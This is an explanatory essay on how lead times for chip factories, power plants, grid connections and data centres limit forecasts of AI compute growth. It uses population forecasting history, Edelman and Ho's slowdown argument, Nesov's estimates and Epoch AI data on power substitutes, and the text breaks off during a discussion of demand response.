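# Physical lead times as limits on AI forecasts

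## What makes an input to a forecast locked in

A lead time is the time from a firm decision or order to working output. Several inputs to artificial intelligence have lead times of years, including chip factories, the machines inside them, gas turbines, connections to the electricity grid and people with the right training. Many forecasts of AI progress start from an estimate of how fast compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, will grow. If a chip factory takes longer to build than the period a forecast covers, then every factory that can produce chips within that period already exists or is under construction. A forecaster could then make part of the forecast by counting those factories.

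For about a century, demographers have been able to predict roughly how many adults a country will have twenty years later, because those people are already alive. Their record shows how far forecasters can rely on things that already exist.

### People already born and people not yet born

People who turn 20 in 2046 are born in 2026. By the end of 2026, a national statistics office can count that year's births, so to forecast the number of 20-year-olds in 2046 it only has to estimate deaths and migration. It has no such starting point for births in 2040, which depend on decisions that the parents, some of them still at school, haven't made yet.

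The United States in 1945 is a convenient worked example because the figures are in print and the outcome is now known. *Forecasts of the Population of the United States 1945-1975* (Whelpton, Eldridge and Siegel, 1947), a Census Bureau publication, puts the number of children under five on April 1, 1945 at 13,058,000. Twenty years later the survivors would be aged 20 to 24. The volume also gives death rates for 1940–44, which allow a rough calculation of how many would reach that age. The rates below are for white children, averaged over boys and girls. The average child in the group is two and a half years old at the start, and the rate for ages 15–19 is interpolated.

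| Age | Deaths per 1,000 a year | Years spent at that age | Deaths per 1,000 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 5–9 | 0.95 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 10–14 | 0.85 | 5 | 4.25 |
| 15–19 | 1.3 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 20–24 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | | 20 | 25.5 |

The higher death rates of babies and of nonwhite children bring the loss to about 3 percent, which leaves some 12.7 million people aged 20 to 24 in 1965. If the death rates doubled, that number would fall by another 0.4 million. Even if nobody died, it would rise by only 0.4 million. Migration is the larger unknown. Whelpton and colleagues calculated that net immigration of one million people every five years would make the total population 2.9 percent larger by 1965. The starting count also needed care, because census-takers miss some small children.

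So the forecast for this group could be off by a few percent. The errors were much larger for children not yet born in 1945. At the end of the 1950s, Campbell's *The Expected Growth of Population in the United States* reviewed the same forecasts. Even the series that assumed high fertility put births 18 percent too low for 1945–49 and 27 percent too low for 1950–54.

### How forecasters missed the baby boom

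Before the Second World War, scholars took it for granted that American population growth was coming to an end (Easterlin, Fuchs and Kuznets, 1980, *American Population since 1940*). The management writer Peter Drucker (1985) says in *Innovation and Entrepreneurship* that a group of leading experts President Roosevelt called together in 1938 unanimously predicted that the population would peak at around 140 million in 1943 or 1944 and then slowly decline.

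Late in 1942, Whelpton and a colleague prepared projections of the U.S. population that ran forward from 1940. The highest put it at 137.7 million in April 1945. The actual figure was about 139.3 million, so the projection was only about 1 percent too low after five years. Most of the shortfall was in children under five, who numbered 13.06 million against a forecast of 11.7 to 12.0 million, an error of 8 to 11 percent. For everyone aged five and over, the highest projection was about 0.4 percent too low. The lowest and highest projections for the whole population differed by just 420,000 people, a range far too narrow to include the actual figure.

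Whelpton and colleagues saw this and made only minor changes to their assumptions about fertility. In their medium series, birth rates resumed their long decline after a brief wartime rise, and the population peaked at about 165 million around 1990. Their forecasts for 1975 ranged from 151 to 185 million. Their highest forecast for 1970 was 177 million, which Campbell expected the country to reach in June 1959, eleven years early. According to Drucker, the population was 240 million by 1985.

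The forecasters' arithmetic was careful, but on Campbell's account they misread the birth rate. They extended the trend in annual rates, which depend both on how many children women eventually have and on when they have them. Many women put off marriage and childbirth during the depression and the war, which made the rates of the 1930s look like a lasting move to smaller families. After the war, these women had the children they had postponed, while younger women married earlier and had children sooner. These changes in timing mattered more than changes in eventual family size, so the seemingly steady trend lasted only as long as the circumstances that produced it.

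A forecast can also look good by luck. Campbell cites Whelpton's 1927 projections, which were 4.6 percent too high by 1940, almost exactly right in 1950 and 4.3 percent too low by 1955. The 1950 figure was close because the low birth rates of the 1930s and the high ones of the 1940s cancelled out.

### The record at ten and twenty years

*An Evaluation of Population Projections by Age* (Smith and Tayman, 2003) compared five sets of Census Bureau projections with later census counts. The table shows errors as percentages, and a plus sign means the projection was too high. The column for ages 25–64 gives the lowest and highest errors among its four ten-year age groups.

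| Published | Target | Under 5 | 5–14 | 15–24 | 25–64 | 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 1960 | −14.2 | +0.9 | +1.0 | −0.6 to +2.0 | −5.6 | −1.7 |
| 1953 | 1970 | +7.4 | −9.7 | −0.9 | −1.9 to +1.1 | −5.8 | −2.3 |
| 1962 | 1970 | +36.1 | +2.4 | −1.5 | −1.1 to +1.0 | −0.4 | +3.2 |
| 1962 | 1980 | +83.6 | +44.1 | −1.9 | −3.3 to −0.6 | −4.8 | +10.9 |
| 1972 | 1980 | +22.4 | +0.7 | −3.4 | −3.1 to −1.5 | −6.4 | −0.6 |
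| 1972 | 1990 | +18.9 | +22.0 | −3.6 | −3.6 to −2.3 | −11.1 | +1.1 |
| 1983 | 1990 | +4.6 | +0.5 | −4.2 | −0.3 to +0.6 | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| 1983 | 2000 | −8.1 | −6.8 | −8.6 | −9.2 to −1.6 | +0.1 | −5.0 |
| 1992 | 2000 | −1.4 | −2.7 | −3.2 | −6.2 to −1.1 | −0.3 | −2.3 |

The Bureau's 1962 projections for 1980 are the clearest case. After failing to predict the boom, forecasters also failed to predict its end, and they expected almost twice as many small children as there turned out to be. The error was 44 percent for people under 15, none of whom had been born when the Bureau published, but only 2 percent for people aged 15 to 24, most of whom had been.

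Two other entries matter more for using the method elsewhere. Every American aged 25 to 34 in 2000 was alive in 1983, wherever they were living, but the 1983 projection for that group was 9.2 percent too low. Births cannot explain the gap, and too few people die at those ages for deaths to explain it. Changes in census coverage may account for a little, but most of the gap must be people who arrived from abroad. The other entry is the Bureau's 1972 projection of the number of people over 65 in 1990, all of whom were already well into middle age in 1972. It was 11.1 percent too low, probably because more of them survived than forecasters had expected.

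Evidence from other countries fits this pattern. Keilman (1998) found that after 15 years, forecasts for industrialized countries were often up to 30 percent too high for children under five and 15 percent or more too low for women over 85. He concluded that the older forecasts were useful for perhaps 10 to 15 years. For Australia, CEPAR, a research centre on population ageing, finds that forecasts of the number of people aged 55 and over stay accurate for at least 20 years. Forecasts for younger adults lose accuracy sooner because of migration, and those for children are accurate for only a few years. Totals can be more accurate than their parts. The US National Academies report an error of just 4 percent in a world projection made 40 years earlier, and migration does not affect the world total.

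### Predetermined elements and hard trends

Writers on business planning turned this contrast into a general method. Pierre Wack, an economist who ran scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, centred it on "predetermined elements". Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, used the term for events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, "but whose consequences have not yet unfolded". For example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later and at Benares two days after that. He warned that there are seldom enough such elements to support a single forecast, and that planners should give decision makers an equally careful account of what remains uncertain.

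At Shell, the method was most useful for ruling out possible futures. In 1972 many managers expected oil supply to keep growing smoothly with demand. Wack's team listed what that would require by 1985, including 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30 percent in each oil province individually, and very low in all of them together. The team called this the "three miracles" scenario because it also required producing countries to pump oil against their own interests and no emergency ever to require spare capacity. By 1973 the planners regarded a disruption as predetermined, although they didn't know when it would come or how much prices would rise. They could name only two developments that would delay it: a country able to spend the revenue could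 discover reserves on the scale of the Middle East's, or consuming countries could seize producing ones.

That short list is worth copying, because a forecaster who believes something is locked in should be able to say what would unlock it. But Wack's category is broad. It covers both rain that has already fallen on the Ganges, which gravity will carry downstream, and the judgement behind the Shell forecast about how governments would see their interests. That judgement was good, but it is weaker support for a forecast than the rain.

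Drucker called the idea "the future that has already happened". Claremont Graduate University's *10 Peter Drucker Quotes for Navigating Chaotic and Challenging Times* (2025) cites an early use of the phrase in his 1964 book *Managing for Results*. *The Daily Drucker*, a collection of his writings, explains it as the time lag between a break in the economy or society appearing and its full impact. His favourite example was population. He wrote in 1985 that demographic shifts may be impossible to predict, but their consequences arrive on a known timetable, since a newborn needs a kindergarten place in five years and joins the labour force in nineteen or twenty.

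Drucker's own examples show how easily a forecast can mix locked-in inputs with less certain ones. In 1957 he forecast ten to twelve million American college students by the 1970s, and he reports that he was right. He had combined the rise in births, which had already happened, with a rise in the share of young people going to college, which had to continue for the forecast to hold, and did. Labour analysts in 1972 and 1973 knew how many women there were but wrongly assumed that a declining share of them would take jobs. Ten years later, 64 percent of women under fifty were in the labour force, the highest rate on record. Drucker also remarked that everyone in the American labour force of 2000 was already alive in 1985, "though not necessarily living in the United States", and some were children in Mexican villages at the time.

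The terms "hard trend" and "soft trend" come from the business speaker Daniel Burrus. *Improve Planning by Separating Hard Trends from Soft Trends* defines a hard trend as "a future fact that cannot be changed" and a soft trend as something that might happen. The retirement of the baby boomers is a hard trend, while a given company recording what they know before they leave is a soft one. The distinction is useful, but Burrus applies the "hard" label too broadly. *Hard Trends Are Easy to Find If You Know Where to Look* counts more government regulation and more capable technology as certainties along with ageing, and elsewhere he uses the exponential growth of processing power to date his forecasts. Ageing is locked in because the people are already born, but processing power grows because companies keep deciding to pay for research and factories, and legislatures can repeal rules.

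Strictly defined, a hard trend is a development already determined by things that exist or are under way. A soft trend is a regularity that continues only while choices, prices or technology stay as they are. The falling birth rate of the 1930s was therefore a soft trend, however long it had lasted, and so is any growth curve for compute extrapolated only from past growth.

### When a lead time gives a ceiling

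A ceiling is an upper bound on what can exist by a given date. For any input, whatever is available on that date has to come from somewhere, and the possible sources make a short sum:

available supply ≤ what already works + pipeline due by the date + new orders finished by the date + supply diverted from other users + substitutes

The pipeline here means projects that somebody has ordered, permitted or begun to build but that do not work yet. A forecaster can count the first two terms. The ceiling is close to certain only if the other three are near zero, and that takes four conditions:

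1. The lead time is longer than the forecast horizon, so that an order placed today arrives too late to count.
2. Money cannot shorten it.
3. There is no adequate substitute.
4. No existing supply can move over from other users.

Suppose that 100 machines are at work and 30 are under construction, 20 of them due within two years, and that a new machine takes four years to deliver. If all four conditions hold, the ceiling two years from now is 120. If buyers can pay for extra shifts and faster shipping, the ceiling may be 130. If another industry owns 50 similar machines and would sell them at the right price, the ceiling is higher still. If engineers find a way to do the job with an older type of machine, the number of new machines no longer limits how much work can be done. For a forecast six years ahead, machines that nobody has ordered yet will have time to arrive, so the ceiling depends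 on how many the makers can build.

The number of 20-year-olds in the world in 2046 meets all four conditions. No amount of money can produce a 20-year-old in less than twenty years, and the world cannot recruit from elsewhere. Few other quantities meet the conditions as well. The number of 20-year-olds in one rich country fails on diversion because people migrate, and the 9 percent error for young American adults in 2000 gives some idea of how large an error migration can cause. The size of the workforce is even less locked in. People outside it can take jobs, as American women did in the 1970s, and Drucker expected automation to let factories produce three or four times as much with a third of the manual workers. For industrial equipment, whether each condition holds depends on the particular factories, contracts and prices.

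A lead time sets an upper limit on what can exist by a given date, because it rules out anything that nobody has started in time, but it does not guarantee that projects already started will be finished. Owners cancel projects when demand or financing fails, contractors run late, and a completed building may stand idle because some other part is missing. In population forecasts, the upper and lower limits are nearly the same because so few children die. In the 1945 example, about 97 percent of the group would reach their early twenties, so one count serves as both limits. Construction projects have no comparable table of survival rates. A forecaster who adds up everything in the pipeline knows only the most that could exist, and needs separate evidence on completion rates before treating that total as a prediction.

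### From wafer to power supply

Compute depends on a chain of such inputs. The chain begins in a chip factory, which prints circuits onto thin silicon discs called wafers. The industry measures a factory's capacity in wafers per month. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Other plants cut the wafers into chips and mount each AI processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Because processors differ in computing power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the compute of one H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. The processors go into servers, and the servers into data centres. The industry measures a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts or, for the largest, gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 megawatts). An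 H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so one gigawatt could run at most 1.4 million of them, and in practice considerably fewer, because the rest of the server, the networking and the cooling also need power. The electricity comes from on-site generators, often gas turbines, or through a grid connection, for which large users and new power plants wait in an interconnection queue. In either case it normally passes through transformers that change its voltage. Engineers and electricians have to build and run all of this. Each link has its own lead time, and chips and power add no compute without each other, so the scarcest link at any moment limits the whole chain.

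## The case that lead times will slow compute growth

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argued that compute would soon grow more slowly. They wrote that bigger projects take longer to build, and that investors want to see what one project earns before they pay for a much bigger one. Longer projects therefore delay both that evidence and the start of the next project.

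### Bigger steps take longer

Edelman and Ho expect investors to grow compute in smaller steps, perhaps tenfold each, and to decide after each step whether to continue. They think investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, because it would cost at least a thousand times as much and nobody knows what it would earn. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

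Each step then runs into something slower to obtain. Their estimates are as follows, with spending in inflation-adjusted dollars for a single AI company.

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
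| Significantly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

A company that needs a few thousand chips for several weeks can reserve them from a cloud provider within days. One that needs tens of thousands usually buys them and waits tens of weeks for delivery. Hundreds of thousands often need a new building, and a million or more may need a new power plant as well. A company spending $300 billion might want tens or hundreds of millions of chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips, produced one to two million H100s in 2024, so Edelman and Ho conclude that existing factories may not be enough.

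Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold rise in compute adds roughly a year of lead time overall. A straight line through the midpoints of the table gives almost exactly that, but the result depends heavily on the last row, the new factory. Without that row, the line rises by about nine months per tenfold. Edelman and Ho call a year their best guess, but near the end they write as if the estimate were 8 months and say that 4 is plausible.

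### From 2030 to 2035

Their worked example is OpenAI, which they say had a little over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. They infer its growth rate from its spending on compute, which rose 2.2 times, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to about $13 billion a year later. At that rate, OpenAI's compute would grow tenfold in 2.9 years. It would reach $1 trillion, or 67 times $15 billion, in 5.3 years, at the end of 2030.

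If each tenfold rise takes a year longer, 3.9 years instead of 2.9, growth falls from 2.2 to about 1.8 times a year. The trillion-dollar cluster then arrives about 1.8 years late, near the end of 2032. Edelman and Ho give a later date, around 2035, and explain that the delays "accumulate". They don't show the calculation, but at least one assumption produces their date.

Suppose OpenAI's compute grows in steps of 2.2 times, each of which used to take a year. One such step is about a third of the way to a tenfold rise (the logarithm of 2.2 is 0.34). If a tenfold rise adds 8 months to the lead time, each step adds 2.7 months. Now suppose that every step has to wait for all the extra lead time built up so far. The first step takes 2.7 months longer than it used to, the second 5.5 months longer and the fifth nearly 14 months longer. For n steps, the total delay in months is

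8 × 0.34 × n(n + 1)/2

Over the 5.3 steps needed to reach a trillion dollars, that adds up to nearly four years and moves the date from the end of 2030 to the end of 2034. Growth keeps slowing, reaching about 1.4 times a year by the fifth step. On the same assumption, a full year per tenfold increase moves the date to late 2036. If each step waits only for the extra time that earlier steps built up, the date is 2035, so the published date fits either figure.

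The gap between 2032 and 2035 comes from an assumption about when companies place orders. The table below shows when a trillion-dollar stock would arrive under three ordering policies and the three figures that Edelman and Ho mention.

| When the company orders each step | 4 months per tenfold | 8 months per tenfold | 1 year per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early enough to allow for the longer lead time | end of 2030 | end of 2030 | end of 2030 |
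| On the old schedule | mid-2031 | early 2032 | late 2032 |
| Only once the previous step is working | late 2032 | late 2034 | late 2036 |

A company that foresees longer lead times and orders earlier loses no time. So lead times slow growth only when combined with something else, such as cautious investors or buyers who fail to plan ahead. In the terms used for population forecasts, the time needed to build a chip factory is fairly hard, while the habit of waiting for results is soft.

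Edelman and Ho's argument is about a company's total compute. A company can make its largest training run grow faster than that total by giving training a bigger share. They thought training compute could keep rising fivefold a year for another one or two years. The shortage would affect experiments sooner, and researchers would have to run fewer or smaller ones.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

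Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) had already predicted a slowdown for a different reason. He expected funding to stop growing. He tracked the largest system used to train a single model. The one planned for Abilene, Texas, in 2026 would have about 160 times the computing power of the one OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022, which means growth by a factor of 3.55 a year.

Two trends produce most of that growth. The cost of the largest system rose from $4–5 billion in 2024 to an expected $22–28 billion in 2026, or about 2.35 times a year. Each year, a dollar also bought about 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before. If costs kept rising at that rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably couldn't happen unless AI had become far more capable by then.

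Once spending stops rising, compute grows only through falling prices, and growth slows to 1.4 times a year. Nesov calculated that training systems might become 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Readers disputed the size of the drop. One based an estimate on chip supply instead of system cost and expected long-run growth of about 1.56 times a year. This assumed that chip production would grow 1.3 times a year and chips would improve 1.2 times. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22. Another reader pointed out that Nvidia's large profit margins could shrink, which would cut the cost of a data centre by 30 to 60 percent. Nesov replied that such a saving would happen only once and would equal less than three years of growth at the slower rate. The second reader also expected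 chip factories to run short of capacity around 2028, in which case extra money would not immediately buy more compute.

Nesov's date depends on how much investors will pay, and by 2026 they were paying much more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that total capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year and that Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. Those figures make $140 billion for one system in 2028 look much more plausible. But capital spending on AI was already close to 1 percent of gross world product and took up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies behind it. It cannot double every year for long unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster, an exception Nesov also made.

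### Do investors wait for results?

The 2035 date depends on investors waiting for each step to pay off before funding the next. Edelman and Ho acknowledged that investors might not wait. They wrote that better benchmarks could show a model's economic value before anyone deploys it, and so could scaling laws for productivity, which are formulas that predict how much more useful a model becomes with more compute.

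In 2026 investors committed money well ahead of deployment. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) counted slightly under $1 trillion of data centre leases, all binding, signed between January and mid-October. They also identified 40 sites at an advanced stage of construction and due in 2027, with a combined capacity of more than 24 GW. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells this data, and its forecast for 2027 is on the high side. When it was forecasting 43 GW, the investor Brad Gerstner thought only about 25 GW would get built that year. SemiAnalysis has since raised its forecast to more than 50 GW. The leases are better evidence than either forecast, because the tenants have to pay whether or not AI earns what they hope.

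These investors could see AI companies' revenue rising month by month. That revenue came from models running on existing compute, so investors could learn something about demand before the next cluster opened. Investors probably do respond to returns, as Edelman and Ho assumed, but the returns arrive continuously. The bottom row of the table of dates therefore looks too pessimistic for the market of 2026.

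A slowdown in compute growth could become realistic again if revenue disappoints. Tenants can't cancel the leases they have signed, but they can stop signing new ones. Growth would continue for a year or two as the leased sites opened, then slow.

### Can the stages run in parallel?

Suppose a company wants to double its compute every year, and each new site takes three years to build. If it starts each site only after the last one opens, its compute doubles every three years, or grows 1.26 times a year. If it starts a new site every year, it always has three under construction, and its compute doubles every year once the first has opened. With overlapping construction, a constant lead time delays the first delivery but doesn't slow growth after that. Growth then slows only while lead times are getting longer, as in the middle row of the table of dates.

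Lead times for different inputs can also overlap. A developer can build the site while a utility connects the power and a chipmaker produces the processors, so the company waits only as long as the slowest of these takes. Edelman and Ho allowed for some of this by choosing low estimates for very large data centres, because builders can work on several buildings at once, although they noted that a developer may use the first building to find problems before starting the rest. They also accepted that companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had finished its Colossus data centre in only 122 days. They still did not expect companies to shorten lead times enough to prevent a slowdown.

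New chip factories are the hardest stage to overlap, because someone has to commit to them four or five years before the demand exists. The table covers a single company, but a factory serves many customers, so the relevant figure is the combined spending of all AI companies. That spending is nearly $1 trillion a year, already about three times the level at which Edelman and Ho expected new factories to become necessary. By their reasoning, chip supply could start to hold back the industry years before any one company spends $300 billion. Until then, one company can still grow quickly by outbidding the others for existing chips.

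### How fast compute has grown since

Two estimates from Epoch AI seem at first to show the predicted slowdown. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that worldwide AI compute had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reported growth by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. Both are growth rates for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, not for the total stock.

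Most of the difference comes from the starting dates. The January data make it possible to compare the same quarter in successive years. The figures below show H100-equivalents sold, in thousands, and the growth over the year before.

| Quarter | Nvidia | Growth | All makers in the data | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 74 | – | 74 | – |
| Q3 2023 | 343 | 4.6× | 394 | 5.3× |
| Q3 2024 | 832 | 2.4× | 1,361 | 3.5× |
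| Q3 2025 | 2,373 | 2.9× | 3,892 | 2.9× |

The jump in 2023 was exceptional. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had created a rush of demand just as Nvidia began to ship the H100 in large numbers, and quarterly additions grew about sixfold that year (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Starting the average in 2024 instead of 2022 leaves out this jump. A trend fitted to the January data from the first quarter of 2024 onwards gives growth of about 2.7 times a year, so leaving out the earlier years accounts for about three-quarters of the drop from 3.3 to 2.5. Newer sales and revised data account for the rest. If anything, this understates the effect of the surge, because the first and last quarters in the January data are incomplete, and without them the trend from 2022 is about 3.9 instead of 3.3.

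The later starting date also avoids a flaw in the earlier data. The series includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, and they account for about 25% of sales in the first quarter of that year. Their addition makes growth between 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was, so the Nvidia column is more reliable for that period.

Growth would probably have fallen from sixfold to 2.5-fold whether or not lead times had lengthened, because few industries could grow sixfold two years running. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, so the pace since 2024 looks more like a return to normal than a new slowdown. Nvidia's own growth picked up between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown after 2024, but they were not statistically significant. It suggests that they may reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next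 generation of chips, because Nvidia had not yet booked any Rubin sales by July 2026. Google's chips had no such lull. Broadcom, which produces them, shipped twice as much computing power in its third quarter of 2026 as in its second.

Fast growth in chip sales doesn't refute Edelman and Ho either. Much of what opened in 2026 was decided on in 2024 and 2025, when, by their estimate, a large site had a lead time of two or three years. A chip factory decided on in 2025 would start producing around 2030, so the longest delays in their table have not had time to appear.

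Sales figures can also hide delays between the sale of a chip and its use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are running. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to start running, about 16 million were running by then, and if they take six months, only about 12 million were. A shortage of buildings or electricity would therefore first lengthen the gap between sale and use, while sales kept rising as before.

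### What AI companies themselves have done

Edelman and Ho were writing about individual AI companies, so worldwide chip sales test their argument only indirectly. The direct evidence so far goes against them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Edelman and Ho modeled growth that started at 2.2 times a year and then slowed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. At the model's starting rate, spending of $13 billion in mid-2025 would have reached about $29 billion by mid-2026.

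These companies managed it partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. In 2025 the worldwide stock of AI compute tripled, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the compute in operation at the end of that year, so they can keep growing faster than the total for a while, but not indefinitely. If they start with 20 percent and keep quadrupling each year while the world's total triples, they reach 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five.

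After that, the two companies can grow no faster than the industry does. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to keep their compute growing fourfold a year, even though each dollar buys about 30 percent more computing power every year. Chipmakers would also need to have already built or started the factories that fill the new orders. A forecast that these two companies will slow down around the end of the decade is therefore easier to defend than a forecast that they will slow down in 2026. The timing depends on how much capacity chipmakers add before then.

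## The case that money and substitutes loosen the limits

Edelman and Ho's table gives a single lead time for each kind of project, but buyers can often choose between a slower route and a faster one. Three months after forecasting a slowdown, the two wrote Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) with Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain. They argued that electricity shortages would probably add months, rather than years, to the time it takes to build US data centres.

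A quoted lead time is usually how long an ordinary customer waits for standard equipment at the usual price. A utility that will run a gas plant for decades wants an efficient one and can wait for it, but an AI company with chips on order may prefer a less efficient plant that arrives sooner.

| Input | Usual route | Lead time | Faster route | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas power | Large, efficient plant | 3–4 years | Small turbines based on jet engines | 1.5–2 years |
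| Solar power | Solar farm with a grid connection | 5–7 years | The data centre's own panels, plus cuts in its use of the grid at peak hours | about 2 years |
| Data centre | 100 MW on an empty site | about 2 years | Existing factory building | 122 days |

The first two rows are Epoch AI's estimates. The last row describes Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, gave the figures for Colossus in its filing for a share offering. Eka's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1* (2026) summarizes the filing.

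If every builder can take the faster routes, electricity meets few of the conditions for a firm limit. Money shortens the wait, one source of power can replace another, and AI companies can buy equipment that other industries had planned to use.

### What expensive electricity adds to the bill

Epoch AI estimates that chips cost roughly ten times as much as power in the most advanced data centres. Suppose a year's use of the chips costs 10 units and a year's electricity costs 1, for a total of 11. If the price of electricity triples, the total rises to 13, an increase of 18 percent. If the price rises tenfold, the total rises to 20, which is still less than double. The true percentage increases would be smaller, because buildings, cooling and networking also add to the bill.

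Waiting for a cheap grid connection can easily cost more than paying extra for electricity. A company that leaves its chips idle for a year while it waits wastes 10 units. If it pays triple for electricity for two years instead, it spends an extra 4 units, about the cost of leaving the chips idle for five months.

In the same calculation, tripling the price of chips would raise the total much more, from 11 to 31. Buyers can therefore spend their way out of a power shortage much more easily than a chip shortage, and the Epoch AI argument covers only power. Epoch AI notes that China builds power plants faster than the United States does but still lacks enough good chips.

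*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents electricity as the tightest constraint on American AI. CSIS disagrees with Epoch AI about how much power is for sale but agrees about what buyers will pay, and finds that developers care far more about how soon power arrives than about its price.

American electricity supply has hardly grown for two decades. Epoch AI attributes this to weak demand, because real electricity prices have barely changed in that time. If demand had outgrown the country's ability to build new supply, prices should have risen. This is reasonable evidence about the past, but it doesn't show how quickly the industry can start growing again after so long with little growth.

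### Generating power on site

Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 30 to 80 GW by 2030, but tests its argument against 100 GW, about a tenth of the country's peak capacity. Adding that much within four or five years would require supply to grow by 2 to 3 percent a year, a rate the United States last saw in the 1980s.

On-site gas generation is the most common way to start running a data centre before its grid connection is ready. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a connection can reach seven years. Small gas turbines based on jet engines take about half as long to arrive as a large plant, although in a few official examples they cost over 50 percent more.

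These turbines also have long waiting lists. CSIS wrote in 2025 that a gas plant can take as little as a year to build, but a project ordering its turbines then was unlikely to run before 2030 because manufacturers' order books were so full. Epoch AI replies that AI companies could buy many of those orders from other customers. That would help AI companies, but the other customers would wait longer and still need electricity from somewhere.

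The research firm Sightline Climate studied 140 large data centres due in 2026 and found that only 3 percent planned to use on-site power exclusively, according to Latitude Media. More than half planned to connect to the grid. Olivia Wang, a Sightline analyst, said that building a private power plant was still economically and operationally difficult at scale.

But the 3 percent figure understates how much on-site power matters. A quarter of the projects had not disclosed a power source, and some of the largest, including OpenAI's Stargate and Meta's Prometheus, combine their own generators with a grid connection. Such a site can open on whichever source arrives first, if it is large enough.

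Solar power is less proven. The United States installed about 40 GW of it in 2024, and at that rate would add 200 GW in five years. Because panels produce nothing at night and little in bad weather, Epoch AI counts that 200 GW as only 40 GW of data centre capacity. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, credits solar farms with only 13 percent of their rated output when it plans for peak demand. By that measure, the 200 GW would count as 26 GW.

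Solar panels are plentiful, so the main delays for solar farms are permits, installation and grid connections. Baranko and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 that data centres run off the grid on their own panels and batteries, with some gas for backup. They estimated that the American Southwest had room for more than 1,000 GW of data centres powered this way, and that a large one could open in about two years.

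Land is one obstacle. At Epoch AI's five-to-one ratio, a data centre drawing a steady gigawatt needs about 5 GW of panels, which would cover 150 square kilometres, or two and a half times the area of Manhattan. The country has enough sunny land for thousands of such sites, but a developer still has to assemble the land for each one. Batteries are another large purchase, although builders can import them or reuse old ones from electric cars. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data centre that would run mainly on solar power.

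### Cutting use at peak hours

The third substitute is demand response, in which a customer agrees to draw less power from the grid when demand is highest. A data centre can do this by postponing work, moving it to another site, or switching to its own batteries and generators. This approach needs hardly any new power plants because utilities build enough capacity for the hottest afternoon or coldest morning of the year, and much of it stands idle the rest of the time.

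A new customer can shorten its wait for a grid connection by agreeing to cut its power use during the hours when the grid is most strained. The slowest and most expensive upgrades are often those needed to serve new customers in those hours, so the utility may be able to connect the customer first and upgrade the lines later.

Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, estimated how much room this would create. They took nine years of hourly demand, from 2016 to 2024, for 22 grid areas that serve 95 percent of the country's peak load. In each area, they treated the highest demand on record in summer and in winter as the most that the system could serve. Then they added a constant new load to every hour and calculated how much of it would have to switch off:

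cut in any hour = existing demand + new load − past peak (or zero, if that is negative)

Suppose the past peak is 100 GW and new data centres would use 10 GW. The data centres run at full power whenever existing demand is below 90 GW. When it reaches 94 GW, they have to give up 4 GW, and at 100 GW they stop using the grid altogether. Norris and colleagues added up these cuts over the year and divided the total by what the new load would have used without them. They then found the largest new load that kept this share at a chosen level.

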